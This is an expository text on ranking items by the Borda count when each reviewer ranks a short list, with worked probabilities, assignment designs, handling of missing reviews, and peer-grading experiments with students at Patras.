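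Estimating a coin's bias from a fixed number of tosses requires only the number of heads. If 30 tosses, made in six rounds of five, give 22 heads, the way the heads fell among the rounds is luck and adds no information about the bias. A rank record adds the same kind of detail to an item's total number of wins. Among items with 22 wins, 1.6% have the record (1,2,2,2,2,5) and 16% have (2,2,2,2,3,3), whether the item is one of the best in the pool or one of the worst. The two records should therefore tie. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic because it contains all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, here x.

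An item's share of wins is also a direct estimate of its position. A paper that wins 22 of its 30 comparisons has probably beaten about 73% of the pool, which puts it about 27% from the top. The typical error of such an estimate, its standard error, is

√( x(1 − x) / k(k − 1) ).

The table gives this error in percentage points of the whole ranking.

| True position from the top | Standard error, k = 6 | Standard error, k = 10 |
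|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 5.3 |

For a paper near the middle of the ranking with k = 6, the estimate is off by 9 points or less about two-thirds of the time. In an exam with 10,000 papers, 9 points is about 900 places, so a student's exact rank near the middle is not very reliable. With ten papers per list, the error falls to about 5 points.

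The estimates are more accurate at both ends of the ranking because a paper's score there depends less on which companions it happens to be grouped with. A middling paper has an even chance of winning each comparison, depending on whether its companion comes from the worse or the better half of the pool. A paper in the top 1% beats almost any companion, and one in the bottom 1% loses to almost any. With k = 6, papers at 45% and 55% finish in the right order about 78% of the time, while papers at 1% and 11%, which are just as far apart, do so about 96% of the time.

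The Borda count still can't pick out the very best paper. Averaged over the whole pool, each of the 31 possible scores is equally common, so about 3.2% of papers win all 30 comparisons. In an exam with 10,000 papers, about 320 would share the top score and be ordered at random. Only about 27% of them would belong to the top 1%. No other type-ordering rule can separate these papers, because they all have the record (1,1,1,1,1,1).

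Under the binomial reading, an item's chance of truly being in the top fifth depends only on its number of wins and rises with that number. If a funder has money for a fifth of the proposals, choosing those with the highest Borda scores therefore maximizes the expected number of funded proposals that are truly in the top fifth, under the same assumptions as the theorem.

### Two items per list, worked in full

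With k = 2, each reviewer says which of two items is better, and each item appears on two lists. An item's record is (1,1) if it wins twice, (1,2) if it wins once, and (2,2) if it never wins. For an item at position x, these records have probabilities (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x², respectively.

Take a random pair of items, the better one at x and the worse one at y. To find the chance that the better item has two wins and the worse one has one, multiply (1 − x)² by 2y(1 − y) and average over all positions with x less than y:

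2 × ∫₀¹ (1 − x)² ( ∫ₓ¹ 2y(1 − y) dy ) dx.

The factor of 2 is needed because the pairs with x less than y fill only half of the square of possible positions. The inner integral is 1/3 − x² + 2x³/3, and the whole expression equals 8/45, or 16/90. The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table.

| | Worse item has 2 wins | Worse item has 1 win | Worse item has 0 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
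| Better item has 2 wins | 10/90 | 16/90 | 19/90 |
| Better item has 1 win | 4/90 | 10/90 | 16/90 |
| Better item has 0 wins | 1/90 | 4/90 | 10/90 |

The Borda count orders the pair correctly whenever the better item has more wins, which happens in 16 + 19 + 16 = 51 cases out of 90. In another 30 cases the items tie, and a coin toss gets half of those right. The expected share of recovered pairs is (51 + 15)/90 = 11/15, or 73.3%.

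Each entry above the table's diagonal is larger than its mirror image below, which illustrates the theorem. A rule that ranked one win above two would replace a 16 with a 4 and lower its expected share to 54/90, or 60%.

*Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014) had already simulated this case with 1,002 papers and correct graders. Over 50 random allocations, the Borda count recovered 73.3% of the pairs on average, exactly as the calculation predicts.

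For k = 2 there is only one sensible way to order the records, so the theorem rules out little. For k = 3 there are several, and the same kind of calculation gives 83.0% for the Borda count and 77.1% for a rule that counts only first places. The first-place rule ignores the difference between second and third place, which matters most for papers in the lower half of the pool because they seldom come first.

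For k = 6, Caragiannis and colleagues predict that the Borda count recovers 92.01% of the pairs. In 1,000 simulated exams with 10,000 papers each, it recovered 92.02% on average. Predictions for other ways of weighting pairs were equally close. For pairs that include a paper from the top 10%, the predicted share was 96.94% and the simulated one 96.95%. For pairs at least 5% apart, both were 95.47%.

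### Where the theorem stops

A type-ordering rule ignores which items appeared on the same list, and a rule that uses this information can do better. Suppose the true order of four papers is A, B, C, D, and four reviewers correctly rank the pairs A and B, B and C, C and D, and A and D. A has two wins, B and C have one each, and D has none. The Borda count leaves the order of B and C to chance, even though a reviewer has compared them directly. A rule that combined the rankings of A over B, B over C, and C over D would recover the whole order.

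The theorem doesn't cover small pools either. In any finite pool, the second-best item can't come third on a correct list, because only one item is better. With k = 3, the records (1,1,3) and (1,2,2) both have four wins, but only (1,2,2) can belong to the second-best item. The total therefore omits some of the record's information about the item's rank. This affects hardly any items in a pool of thousands, but it could matter in a pool of ten.

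Caragiannis and colleagues proved that results for finite pools approach those for the unlimited pool as the number of students grows. However, their bound on the remaining gap is so loose that, for k = 6, it is useless for exams with fewer than about 10⁴⁶ students. In their 2014 simulations, with correct graders and 1,023 papers, the Borda count already recovered 92.0% of the pairs. In the later study, with only 100 papers and graders who make mistakes, it recovered 85.55%, against a prediction of 85.02%. These figures show that the theory predicts the Borda count's accuracy well in fairly small exams, but not that the Borda count is still the best type-ordering rule there.

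Random lists matter more. In one of the 2014 simulations, the organiser split the papers into fixed groups of six, and six reviewers ranked each group. With correct graders, the Borda count's share of recovered pairs fell from 92.0% to 81.6%. Each paper still had 30 comparisons, but they were the same five repeated six times. The binomial calculation with 5 tosses instead of 30 predicts a share of 81.5%, so the loss of independent comparisons explains almost all of the drop.

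Observatories match lists by topic so that reviewers can judge what they read, but this raises a different problem. If every topic has the same mix of strong and weak proposals, a companion from the same topic is still worse with probability 1 − x, and the theorem's reasoning holds. If some topics are stronger than others, an item's wins reflect its place within its topic, not in the whole pool. As an extreme case, suppose one topic contains the top half of a large pool, another contains the bottom half, and no list mixes them. With k = 6, the Borda count would recover 92% of the pairs within each topic but only 50% of those across topics, or about 71% overall. A more sophisticated rule couldn't fix this, because none of the rankings would show which topic was stronger.

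## How many items to give each reviewer, and how to hand them out

Before a review starts, the organiser has to choose the list length k and which items go on each list. Both choices affect the final ranking even if every reviewer ranks correctly.

### What it takes to compare every pair

A review can guarantee the whole true order only if every pair of items shares a list, since only a direct comparison can separate neighbors. An item on k lists has k − 1 companions on each, so it meets at most k(k − 1) others. It has n − 1 others to meet, so the guarantee requires

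k(k − 1) ≥ n − 1.

For 1,000 items, k must be at least 33, because 32 × 31 is only 992. For the 1,843 proposals that ALMA received in April 2026, k would have to be at least 44, but ALMA gives each reviewer ten.

In small pools the condition is easier to meet. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a design in which seven reviewers rank three items each and every pair of the seven items meets exactly once. The lists are 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. If item 1 is the best and item 7 the worst, correct reviewers produce these scores:

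| Item | Lists | Wins on each list | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 145, 167 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 123, 246, 257 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 123, 347, 356 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 145, 246, 347 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 145, 257, 356 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 167, 246, 356 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 167, 257, 347 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each item is compared with every other item once, so its score is the number of items worse than it. The design works however the labels are assigned, so the organiser doesn't need to know anything about the items' quality in advance.

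The same construction works whenever k is one more than a prime number. For k = 6 it covers 31 papers. Twenty-five go in a five-by-five grid, and the other six are spares. Each row plus the first spare makes a list, which gives five lists. A line through the grid takes one paper from each row, moving a fixed number of columns sideways at each step and wrapping around at the edge. The five possible step sizes (0 to 4) and five starting columns give 25 lines. Each step size has its own spare from the remaining five, and adding that spare to each of its lines makes 25 more lists. The six spares form the last list. Two grid papers in different rows lie on exactly one common line because 5 is prime. A class of 31 students could therefore rank all its papers with six papers each, and a class of 57 with eight each.

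This perfect result depends on reviewers making no mistakes. Each pair of items appears together on only one list, so if the reviewer of list 123 puts item 2 above item 1, item 2 finishes first and no other list corrects the mistake.

### How correct reviewers can produce a wrong ranking

With shorter lists, an item's score depends on which other items happen to be on its lists. Suppose six items are numbered from best to worst, and six reviewers correctly rank two items each. The lists are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 5}, {4, 5}, {4, 6} and {1, 6}. Items 1 and 4 have two wins, items 2 and 3 have one, and items 5 and 6 have none. Item 4 therefore finishes above items 2 and 3, although it is worse than both.

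Item 4 shared a reviewer only with items 5 and 6, the two that are worse than it. If the other two items in its group are chosen at random from the remaining five, this happens one time in ten. Item 2 was unlucky because it shared a reviewer with item 1, the only better item. With ties broken at random, the Borda count here orders 11.5 of the 15 pairs correctly on average, or 77%.

A more sophisticated rule couldn't settle the order of items 2 and 4 either, because all six lists agree with the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6 just as well as with the true one. The remedy is to compare each item with more of the others. The typical error in an item's estimated position falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

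### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of items

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that lists don't have to grow with the pool when the organiser uses the Borda count, reviewers are correct, and items are placed on the lists at random. If no two items share more than one list, the expected share of recovered pairs is at least 1 − O(1/k), meaning that the lost share is at most a constant divided by k. For any other way of building the lists, the expected recovered share is at least 1 − O(1/√k). Neither bound depends on the number of items, provided that k is at least 3 and the pool isn't tiny, which for k = 6 means at least 92 items.

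The proof compares a better item with a worse one and bounds the chance that the worse item scores at least as many points.

1. Let r and q be their places in the true order, with r smaller than q, and let λ be the number of lists they share. The better item's expected lead in Borda points is

   D = (k(k − 1) − λ) × (q − r − 1)/(n − 2) + λ.

   For two items 100 places apart in a pool of 1,000, with k = 6 and no shared list, D is about 3 points.

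2. Now reveal the true places of their companions one at a time, and after each one recalculate the expected lead. The successive values form a martingale, a sequence in which the next value equals the present one on average, whatever has happened so far. After the last companion, the expected lead is the actual lead.

3. No single companion can change the expected lead by more than twice the number of its appearances alongside the two items. Square these largest possible changes and call their sum S. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result about martingales, then says that the chance of the lead disappearing is at most

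   exp(−D²/2S).

4. S depends on how the organiser built the lists. If no two items share more than one list, S is at most 16k(k − 1), which is 480 for k = 6. In general it can reach 8k(k − 1)(4k − 3), or 5,040. Repeated companions are costly because of the squaring. One companion that appears six times adds as much to S as 36 companions that appear once.

5. D grows like k² times the gap between the items, measured as a share of the ranking, while the square root of S grows like k when companions don't repeat. The count is therefore likely to confuse only items whose gap is not much larger than 1/k, and such pairs make up a share of all pairs that is also proportional to 1/k. With many repeated companions, the square root of S grows like k√k, and the dangerous gap widens to about 1/√k.

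The pool size drops out because D depends on the gap as a share of the ranking, not on the number of places.

The proof uses martingales because the companions' places are not independent. If one companion is the best item in the pool, no other companion can be. The proof's constants are very loose. For the two items 100 places apart, step 3 shows only that the chance of a wrong order or a tie is at most 99%, while the real chance of a wrong order is about 22% in the middle of the ranking.

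The final lower bounds on the fraction of pairs recovered are 1 − 49.1/k for lists without repeated companions and 1 − 120.3/√k in general. A random order recovers half the pairs, so the first bound is useful only when k is at least 99, and the second only when k is nearly 58,000. The bounds are loose partly because of rounding in the last line of the proof. For lists without repeated companions, the expression just before that line exceeds one half from k = 23, but that is still far more items than a student would accept. The theorem is useful for showing how the error shrinks with k and that six items per reviewer don't become inadequate as a course grows, but an organiser can't use it to predict accuracy.

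### Accuracy by list length and design

Caragiannis and colleagues simulated the Borda count on about 1,000 papers, with graders who ranked their papers correctly and three ways of assigning papers to graders. The figures show the percentage of pairs put in the correct order, averaged over 50 runs.

| k | Random lists | No two papers share more than one list | Fixed groups: the same k graders rank the same k papers |
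|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 81.6 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 84.3 |
| 12 | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.3 |

The results were essentially the same with up to 10,000 papers, as the theorem would suggest.

With random lists of k papers, the share of pairs not recovered is close to 1/(2k), about a hundred times smaller than the proved bound. Doubling the reviewers' work therefore roughly halves the errors. Going from four papers per reviewer to six recovers another 4.5 percentage points of the pairs, going from six to eight adds 2.2, and going from eight to twelve adds only 2.1. Recovering 99% of the pairs in a large pool would take lists of about 45 papers. Real reviews tend to use much shorter lists. The National Science Foundation's pilot used seven items per reviewer and ALMA uses ten, which would recover between 93%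 and 95% of the pairs if every reviewer were correct and the lists were random.

Fixed groups do much worse, with a lost share of about 0.45/√k, because each paper is compared only with the same k − 1 others. For k = 6, each group produces one paper with 30 points, one with 24, one with 18, and so on. With 1,000 papers, about 167 group winners tie for first place, whether their groups were strong or weak. Fixed groups would need about 31 papers each to match the 92% that random lists achieve with six, because only then would each paper be compared with 30 others.

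Repetition causes this loss, and the middle column shows that separation alone does not. For k = 6, the lists in that column came from 33 separate copies of the 31-paper design. No reviewer compared papers from different copies, yet the Borda count recovered 92.1% of the pairs. Each paper shared a reviewer with 30 different papers, and because the organiser filled the copies at random, those 30 were a fair sample of the whole pool.

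Random lists do almost as well in a large pool because they seldom put the same two papers together more than once. In a pool of 1,000 with k = 6, each paper has 30 places for companions, and on average only about 0.4 of them repeat an earlier companion. In a pool of 31, about 10 of the 30 would be repeats, so a careful design is worth the effort for a small class but hardly matters for a large one.

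### Handing out the lists

A simple procedure produces random lists of equal length and gives every item the same number of reviews. It works in rounds.

1. Start with one empty list for each reviewer.
2. Take the items one by one. Place each on a random list that hasn't received an item in this round and doesn't already contain this one. Skip the author's list and those of reviewers with a conflict of interest.
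3. When every item has a place, each list has grown by one. Do this k times.
4. If an item has nowhere to go, start again.

Caragiannis and colleagues use nearly the same method, but they build the lists first and then match them to students. Each student can take any of the n − k lists that don't contain their own paper, and each list suits n − k students, so Hall's theorem guarantees that every student can be matched to a suitable list.

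Conflicts of interest make the assignment less balanced, but rarely enough to matter in a large pool. A valid assignment still exists if every reviewer is allowed to review at least n/2 + k items and every item is allowed to go to at least n/2 + k reviewers. If random placement repeatedly fails, a standard matching algorithm will find a valid assignment.

Expertise is a tighter constraint, since a specialist may be competent to judge only a small part of the pool. Cook, Golany and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Allocation of Proposals to Reviewers to Facilitate Effective Ranking*, pointed out that assigning proposals purely by expertise tends to split them into sets with no reviewers in common, which leaves no basis for merging the sets into one ranking.

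Their method starts from a table of which proposals each reviewer is qualified to review and how many each will take. It chooses lists that cover as many pairs of proposals as possible at least once, breaking ties by how many pairs are covered twice, and so on. For example, three reviewers might be qualified for proposals {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4} but take only two each. The lists {2, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} cover two pairs and leave proposal 1 without a review. The lists {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} cover three pairs and link all four proposals.

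Cook and colleagues tested an exact version of the method, which solves an optimization problem, and a quicker one that repeatedly picks the pair of proposals most in need of a reviewer. With 20 proposals and 40 reviewers, each taking three to five proposals and qualified for about 40% of them, the exact version assigned every pair of proposals to at least one reviewer, and the quicker version missed 9% of the pairs. With 40 proposals and 80 reviewers, each taking three or four, even the best assignment missed 54% of the pairs. That assignment never gave the same pair to two reviewers, so covering more pairs would have required more reviewing.

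A large review shouldn't aim to cover every pair of proposals, because the Borda count can recover the order of 92% of the pairs from direct comparisons of 3%. Avoiding repeated pairs is still good advice at any size, and it agrees with the sparse-list theorem. One drawback for a Borda count is that the assignment method doesn't require every proposal to receive the same number of reviews.

An organiser can check for separate sub-groups by starting from any item, marking everything that shares a list with it, and repeating this for each newly marked item until nothing new appears. Any unmarked items are in a separate sub-group. Even when all the items are linked, the Borda count can still misrank them. Suppose one topic contains the better half of a large pool and another the worse half. Each list has five proposals from one topic and one outsider from the other, and each proposal is the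 outsider on one of its six lists. Every proposal then has 20 comparisons within its topic and 10 outside it. The worst proposal in the strong topic loses all 20 inside and wins all 10 outside, while the best in the weak topic wins all 20 inside and loses all 10 outside. The two are next to each other in the true order, but the weaker one finishes ahead by 20 points to 10.

The Borda count gives a proposal the same credit for beating a weak proposal as for beating a strong one, so each proposal needs to be ranked against others that resemble the whole pool in strength. If some topics have stronger proposals than others, the organiser should give each reviewer a mix of topics, as far as expertise allows, or use a rule that accounts for the strength of the competing proposals.

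### Missing reviews

Even a carefully balanced assignment becomes uneven once some reviewers fail to deliver. Suppose the organiser planned six lists of six for every paper. Paper X has all its reviews and 25 wins in 30 comparisons. Paper Y is missing one review and has 23 wins in 25. Only one reviewer of paper Z delivered, and it won all 5 of its comparisons. Four reasonable ways of counting give four different orders:

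| Paper | Wins | Wins minus losses | Share of wins | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 20 | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| Y | 23 | 21 | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 100% | 85.7% |
| Order | X, Y, Z | Y, X, Z | Z, Y, X | Y, Z, X |

Scoring each item by its number of wins treats every missing comparison as a loss, so authors lose points when their reviewers fail to make comparisons. Scoring by wins minus losses instead treats a missing comparison as a draw.

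The share of wins leaves out missing comparisons. Merrifield and Saari divide each total by m(m − 1), where m is the list length, to get a score between 0 and 1. This doesn't affect the order if every review arrives, but if some are missing, the organiser should divide by the number of comparisons that took place. However, a plain share gives a short record as much weight as a long one, so Z finishes first with only one list.

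The adjusted share is (wins + 1)/(comparisons + 2), a formula that goes back to Laplace. Before the review, a paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the true order. If the lists are random and the reviewers correct, the formula therefore gives the average share of the pool that a paper with this record beats. Under those assumptions, it is the best of the four choices. It also gives the same order as the Borda count when all papers have the same number of comparisons. It is still better to keep a few spare reviewers, because one review provides less information than six, whichever formula is used.

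Wins minus losses has the strongest backing from voting theory. Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett (2014) extended the Borda count to ballots that leave some pairs of items uncompared in *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots*. Koffi (2015) explains in *Exploring a Generalized Partial Borda Count Voting System* that every item starts with n − 1 points on each ballot, and for each comparison one point moves from the lower item to the higher. An item ends up with two points for each item below it and one for each item it wasn't compared with, which equals n − 1 plus its wins minus its losses.

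Cullinan and colleagues proved that on such ballots only this count satisfies Young's four axioms of neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. A plain count of wins fails cancellation. Suppose one reviewer ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and neither ranks C. Every pair is evenly balanced, so cancellation requires all three items to tie, but C finishes last because it has no wins.

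The share of wins passes that test but fails consistency. Suppose A wins 5 of 5 comparisons in one group of reviewers and 10 of 25 in another, while B wins 22 of 25 and 1 of 5. A has the higher share in both groups, but B has the higher share overall, with 23 wins in 30 to A's 15. This reversal is a weaker objection in a review than in an election, where it would look absurd for the overall result to contradict both districts. Each comparison in a review is evidence about quality, and A's perfect score in the first group came from a single list, so it is reasonable to trust the combined record.

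### Lists of different lengths

If some reviewers rank more items than others, the organiser also has to decide how much each list should count, because first place earns 2 points on a list of three and 10 on a list of eleven. One solution is to divide the points on each list by its length minus one, so that every list runs from 0 to 1, and then average over the lists. Another is to divide each item's total wins by its total comparisons. A paper that comes first on a list of three and sixth on a list of eleven scores (1 + 0.5)/2, or 75%, by the first method and 7/12, or 58%, by the second.

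When reviewers are correct and lists are random, pooling is more accurate, because every comparison is equally informative and the longer list contains five times as many. In this example, averaging over lists makes the typical error about a third larger. The case for pooling is weaker when reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer misreads a paper and puts it last on a list of eleven, the paper loses up to ten wins, and averaging over lists limits the damage. Keeping the lists nearly equal in length is the simplest way to avoid choosing between the two methods.

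In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss studied the same question with axioms. In one of their examples, one grader ranks three submissions, which gives 3 comparisons, and another ranks all twenty, which gives 190. They consider rules that weight each comparison based on how many comparisons the same person made, then choose the ranking that agrees with the greatest total weight.

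Two axioms lead to opposite answers about how to weight comparisons. Under the first, if neither A nor B is ever compared with anything else, the majority between them should decide their order. This forces every comparison to have the same weight. The second is meant to make pacts between voters harmless. If several people each report one comparison, and these don't contradict one another, the result shouldn't change if each of them reports the whole set instead. This forces each person's comparisons to share a fixed total weight.

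Under the second answer, first place among three items gets 2/3 of a Borda point, and first place among twenty gets 1/10. This makes little sense in peer grading, where beating nineteen papers is better evidence than beating two, though it may suit voters who trade favors. Three graders who independently make three comparisons each also provide more evidence than three who make only one each. The majority axiom, which leads to equal weight for every comparison, therefore fits a review better.

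### Voting rules for incomplete ballots, and two meanings of "modified Borda count"

Much of the research on Borda counts for incomplete ballots concerns voters who leave out the options they like least. In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three rules for scoring such ballots. If a voter ranks three options out of ten, all three rules give the ranked options 9, 8 and 7 points. The pessimistic rule gives each unranked option 0, the optimistic rule gives it 6, and the averaged rule gives it 3, the mean of the remaining scores from 0 to 6. Of the three, only the averaged rule satisfies Young's cancellation axiom.

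All three assume that an unranked option is worse than every ranked one. This is often true for a voter who stops after three favorites, but not for a reviewer who never received the other proposals. If every proposal has the same number of reviews and all lists are equally long, the three rules still produce the normal Borda order, because each proposal gets the same total for the lists it isn't on. If some proposals have more reviews, the rules favor them, since even last place on a list of three earns 7 points and absence earns at most 6. Terzopoulou and Endriss also describe "shortsighted Borda", which gives unranked options the same points as the last ranked one. It differs from the count of wins only by a constant on each ballot, and they consider it better suited to unranked items that the voter hasn't compared with the others.

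The name "modified Borda count" has two main meanings. In grant and telescope review, it means counting points within each reviewer's own list. Merrifield and Saari use it for a count that runs from m − 1 down to 0 on a list of m applications. *Examination of the scientific review process* (Harrus, 2015) recommends a modified Borda count for panels in which some members have conflicts of interest. A member with C conflicts among N proposals ranks the other N − C, and the first of these gets N − C − 1 points.

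In elections, "modified Borda count" means a rule that encourages voters to rank every option. If a first choice among ten options always earned 9 points, voters could help their favorite most by ranking nothing else, and if everyone did so, the election would only count first choices. Under the modified rule, a voter who ranks m options gives m points to the first, m − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last, while unranked options get nothing. A favorite therefore gets 1 point if the voter ranks nothing else and 10 points if the voter ranks all ten options.

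The Borda count gives almost the same points to a ranked list in an election as in a review, but items can be missing from the list for different reasons. A voter chooses not to rank an option, while a reviewer may have to leave out a proposal because of a conflict of interest. The missing item gets no points either way, so an organiser who adds up the points as voting software does will penalise a proposal for every conflict of interest on the panel. Dividing each proposal's points by the number of comparisons it was in avoids this, provided that the last item on each list gets 0 points rather than 1.

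## Reviewers who make mistakes: evidence from peer grading

The Borda count is the best type-ordering rule when every reviewer ranks correctly, but students grading one another make mistakes. Careless graders can rank an excellent paper near the bottom, so the erratic record (1,1,1,2,5,6) may deserve a higher place than the steady record (2,2,2,3,3,3), even though it has one fewer win. This depends on how often students make such mistakes.

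### The noise matrix

Caragiannis and colleagues describe graders' mistakes with a noise matrix, a table of the chances that a grader ranks a paper i-th on a list when it is truly j-th. For a grader who makes no mistakes, the chance is 1 when i equals j and 0 otherwise.

One way to fill in the table is to invent a population of graders. The main model for this resembles one by the statistician Colin Mallows. It is Condorcet's model, except that each grader's chance p of getting a comparison right is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, and the more reliable graders also write the better papers. In a simulation of a billion such graders, the best of six papers came first on 63% of lists and last on 2.5%.

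The matrix gives the chance that a paper at any point in the true order gets each place on a grader's list. A paper 10% from the top is truly the best on 59% of its lists, second-best on 33% and third-best on 7%. Mallows-type graders rank it first in 63% of the cases where it is truly the best, 18% where it is second-best and 8% where it is third-best, so it comes first on about 44% of its lists overall.

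The next table compares two papers in this way. Each entry is the better paper's probability of receiving a given place divided by the worse paper's.

| Place received | Correct graders, papers at 2% and 10% | Mallows errors, papers at 2% and 10% | Mallows errors, papers at 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
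| 5 | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

When graders are correct, each step down the list multiplies the figure by the same factor, here about 0.18. Every step is therefore equally strong evidence, which is why the Borda count's equal spacing of points is optimal.

If reviewers' errors follow the Mallows model, the steps in points between adjacent places should be unequal. When both papers being compared are strong, a last place is almost certainly a reviewer's mistake, and such mistakes are about equally common for both. A second place is stronger evidence than a last place that a paper is the weaker of the two, because the slightly weaker paper often deserves second place. When both papers are middling, first and second place are worth nearly the same and the largest steps are in the middle of the list, so no single set of points fits both cases.

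The weight of a whole record is the product of the figures for its six places. For papers at 20% and 40% from the top, the steady record has a 73% probability of belonging to the better paper when graders are correct, but with Mallows errors, the erratic record has a 77% probability of belonging to the better paper.

### Computing the best rule

Given a noise matrix, the best type-ordering rule can be computed as follows.

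1. For each position in the true order, work out the chance of each place, as in the example above.
2. Multiply these chances over the k lists, and by the number of ways the ranks could be shared among the graders. This gives the chance of each record.
3. For each pair of records S and T, compute the weight W(S, T). This is the chance that, in a random pair of papers, the better one has record S and the worse one has T. An organiser who cares more about some pairs can count them more heavily here.
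4. If W(S, T) is larger than W(T, S), record S should go above T. Draw an arrow from S to T.
5. If the arrows form no circles, they give the best order of the records. Otherwise, look for the order that loses the least, where each arrow that points the wrong way costs the difference between its two weights.

The last step is called the feedback arc set problem. For k = 6, the 462 records have too many possible orders to try them all, but circles were rare. With Mallows errors, the largest group of records linked by circles had 20 members. Caragiannis reports that the program tried every order within groups of up to ten records and used the Borda order within larger ones. This shortcut reduced accuracy by less than 0.001 percentage points.

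### Two experiments at Patras

Mallows errors come from a mathematical model, so Caragiannis and colleagues also measured the errors of real students. In spring 2015, 136 students on a computational complexity course at the University of Patras in Greece each ranked six exam papers for a bonus grade.

The researchers constructed the exam papers so that every list had an indisputably correct order. They invented an exam with three questions and wrote 16 answers to the first, 12 to the second and 8 to the third. Combining these in every possible way gave 1,536 papers. The answers ranged from excellent to blank, with seven levels of correctness for the first question, six for the second and five for the third. Two papers could share a list only if one was at least as good as the other on every question and better on at least one, so the correct order didn't depend on how many marks each question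 was worth.

The table shows where the students put the papers, in percent.

| True place | Put 1st | Put 2nd | Put 3rd | Put 4th | Put 5th | Put 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 26 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 32 | 23 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 | 26 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 52 |

Only 7 of the 136 students got the whole order right. On average, the students put 4.0 of the 15 pairs on their lists in the wrong order. They recognised the best and worst papers about half the time, though eight students put the best paper last. They often confused the papers in between, and ranked the fourth-best paper fifth more often than fourth.

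The students also sat a real mid-term exam, and their marks were poor predictors of how well they ranked papers. The very best students ranked well, but the rest varied widely. One student who scored 9 out of 10 put the best paper last and got 11 pairs wrong, while the only student who scored 0 got 3 wrong.

Caragiannis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 241 students, who could practise beforehand on the 2015 data. Thirty-eight got the whole order right, and the average number of wrong pairs fell to 2.6. The best paper came first on 62% of lists. Real exam papers are probably harder to rank, because one may have the better proof and another the better essay.

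### How much the best rule gains

The researchers then computed the best rule for each kind of error and simulated exams with 10,000 students and lists of six. For the Patras errors, they gave each simulated student the ranking and exam mark of a real student chosen at random. The simulations matched the predicted shares of recovered pairs, shown below, to within a tenth of a point.

| Errors | All pairs: best rule | All pairs: Borda | Pairs with a top-10% paper: best rule | Pairs with a top-10% paper: Borda |
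|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patras 2015 | 80.01 | 79.57 | 87.61 | 87.18 |
| Patras 2016 | 85.70 | 85.02 | 91.71 | 90.02 |
| Mallows | 85.15 | 84.38 | 92.05 | 90.52 |
| Random scores | 77.89 | 76.79 | 87.11 | 83.59 |

In the random-scores model, graders sometimes judge a paper by its true quality and sometimes give it a random score. Weaker students give random scores more often.

The researchers tried five ways of choosing which pairs count. The largest gap between the best rule and the Borda count was 0.55 points with the 2015 errors and 1.53 with Mallows errors. It was 1.69 points with the 2016 errors and 3.52 with random scores, in both cases for pairs that include a paper from the top 10%. An organiser who mainly wants to find the best papers therefore has more to gain from a fitted rule. With the 2016 errors, a fitted rule would remove about a sixth of the Borda count's mistakes in those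 pairs.

Over all pairs, better graders mattered far more than a better rule. The Borda count recovered 5.45 points more with the 2016 errors than with the 2015 errors, while switching to the best rule in 2015 would have gained 0.44 points. The two years had different students and slightly different answers, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, an instructor with a few spare hours should probably use them to give students practice papers before fitting a rule.

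Fitting a rule doesn't take much data. The researchers drew a sample of 100 simulated Mallows graders, estimated the noise matrix from it, and computed the best rule for that estimate. On the full population, this rule recovered 84.95% of pairs, compared with 85.15% for the true best rule and 84.38% for the Borda count. It kept about three quarters of the best rule's gain over Borda, and a sample of 1,000 kept nearly all of it. However, sampling real graders requires lists whose correct order is known, which means constructing papers or having staff rank them. The sample also has to resemble the next class, but the errors at Patras changed considerably in one year.

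### When a worse rank helps

Awkwardly, a paper can do better under the best rules when one grader ranks it lower. With Mallows errors, the best rule puts (1,1,1,1,1,6) above (1,1,1,1,1,2), so a paper that five graders rank first does better if the sixth ranks it last rather than second.

The table of evidence above shows why. Five first places show that a paper is very strong. Among very strong papers, a last place is mostly bad luck, while a second place suggests that the paper is slightly weaker than the very best. If two papers with these records are 2% and 10% from the top, the one with the last place is the better paper with a probability of about 54%.

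This is statistically sound but hard to defend to a student. A student with five first places and a second would finish below a classmate with five first places and a last. If the classmate successfully appealed to have the last place changed to a second, their grade would fall. *Students' Perceptions of Peer Grading* (2026) points out that instructors already hesitate to let students grade because of concerns about fairness and reliability, and such a rule would give them another reason to hesitate.

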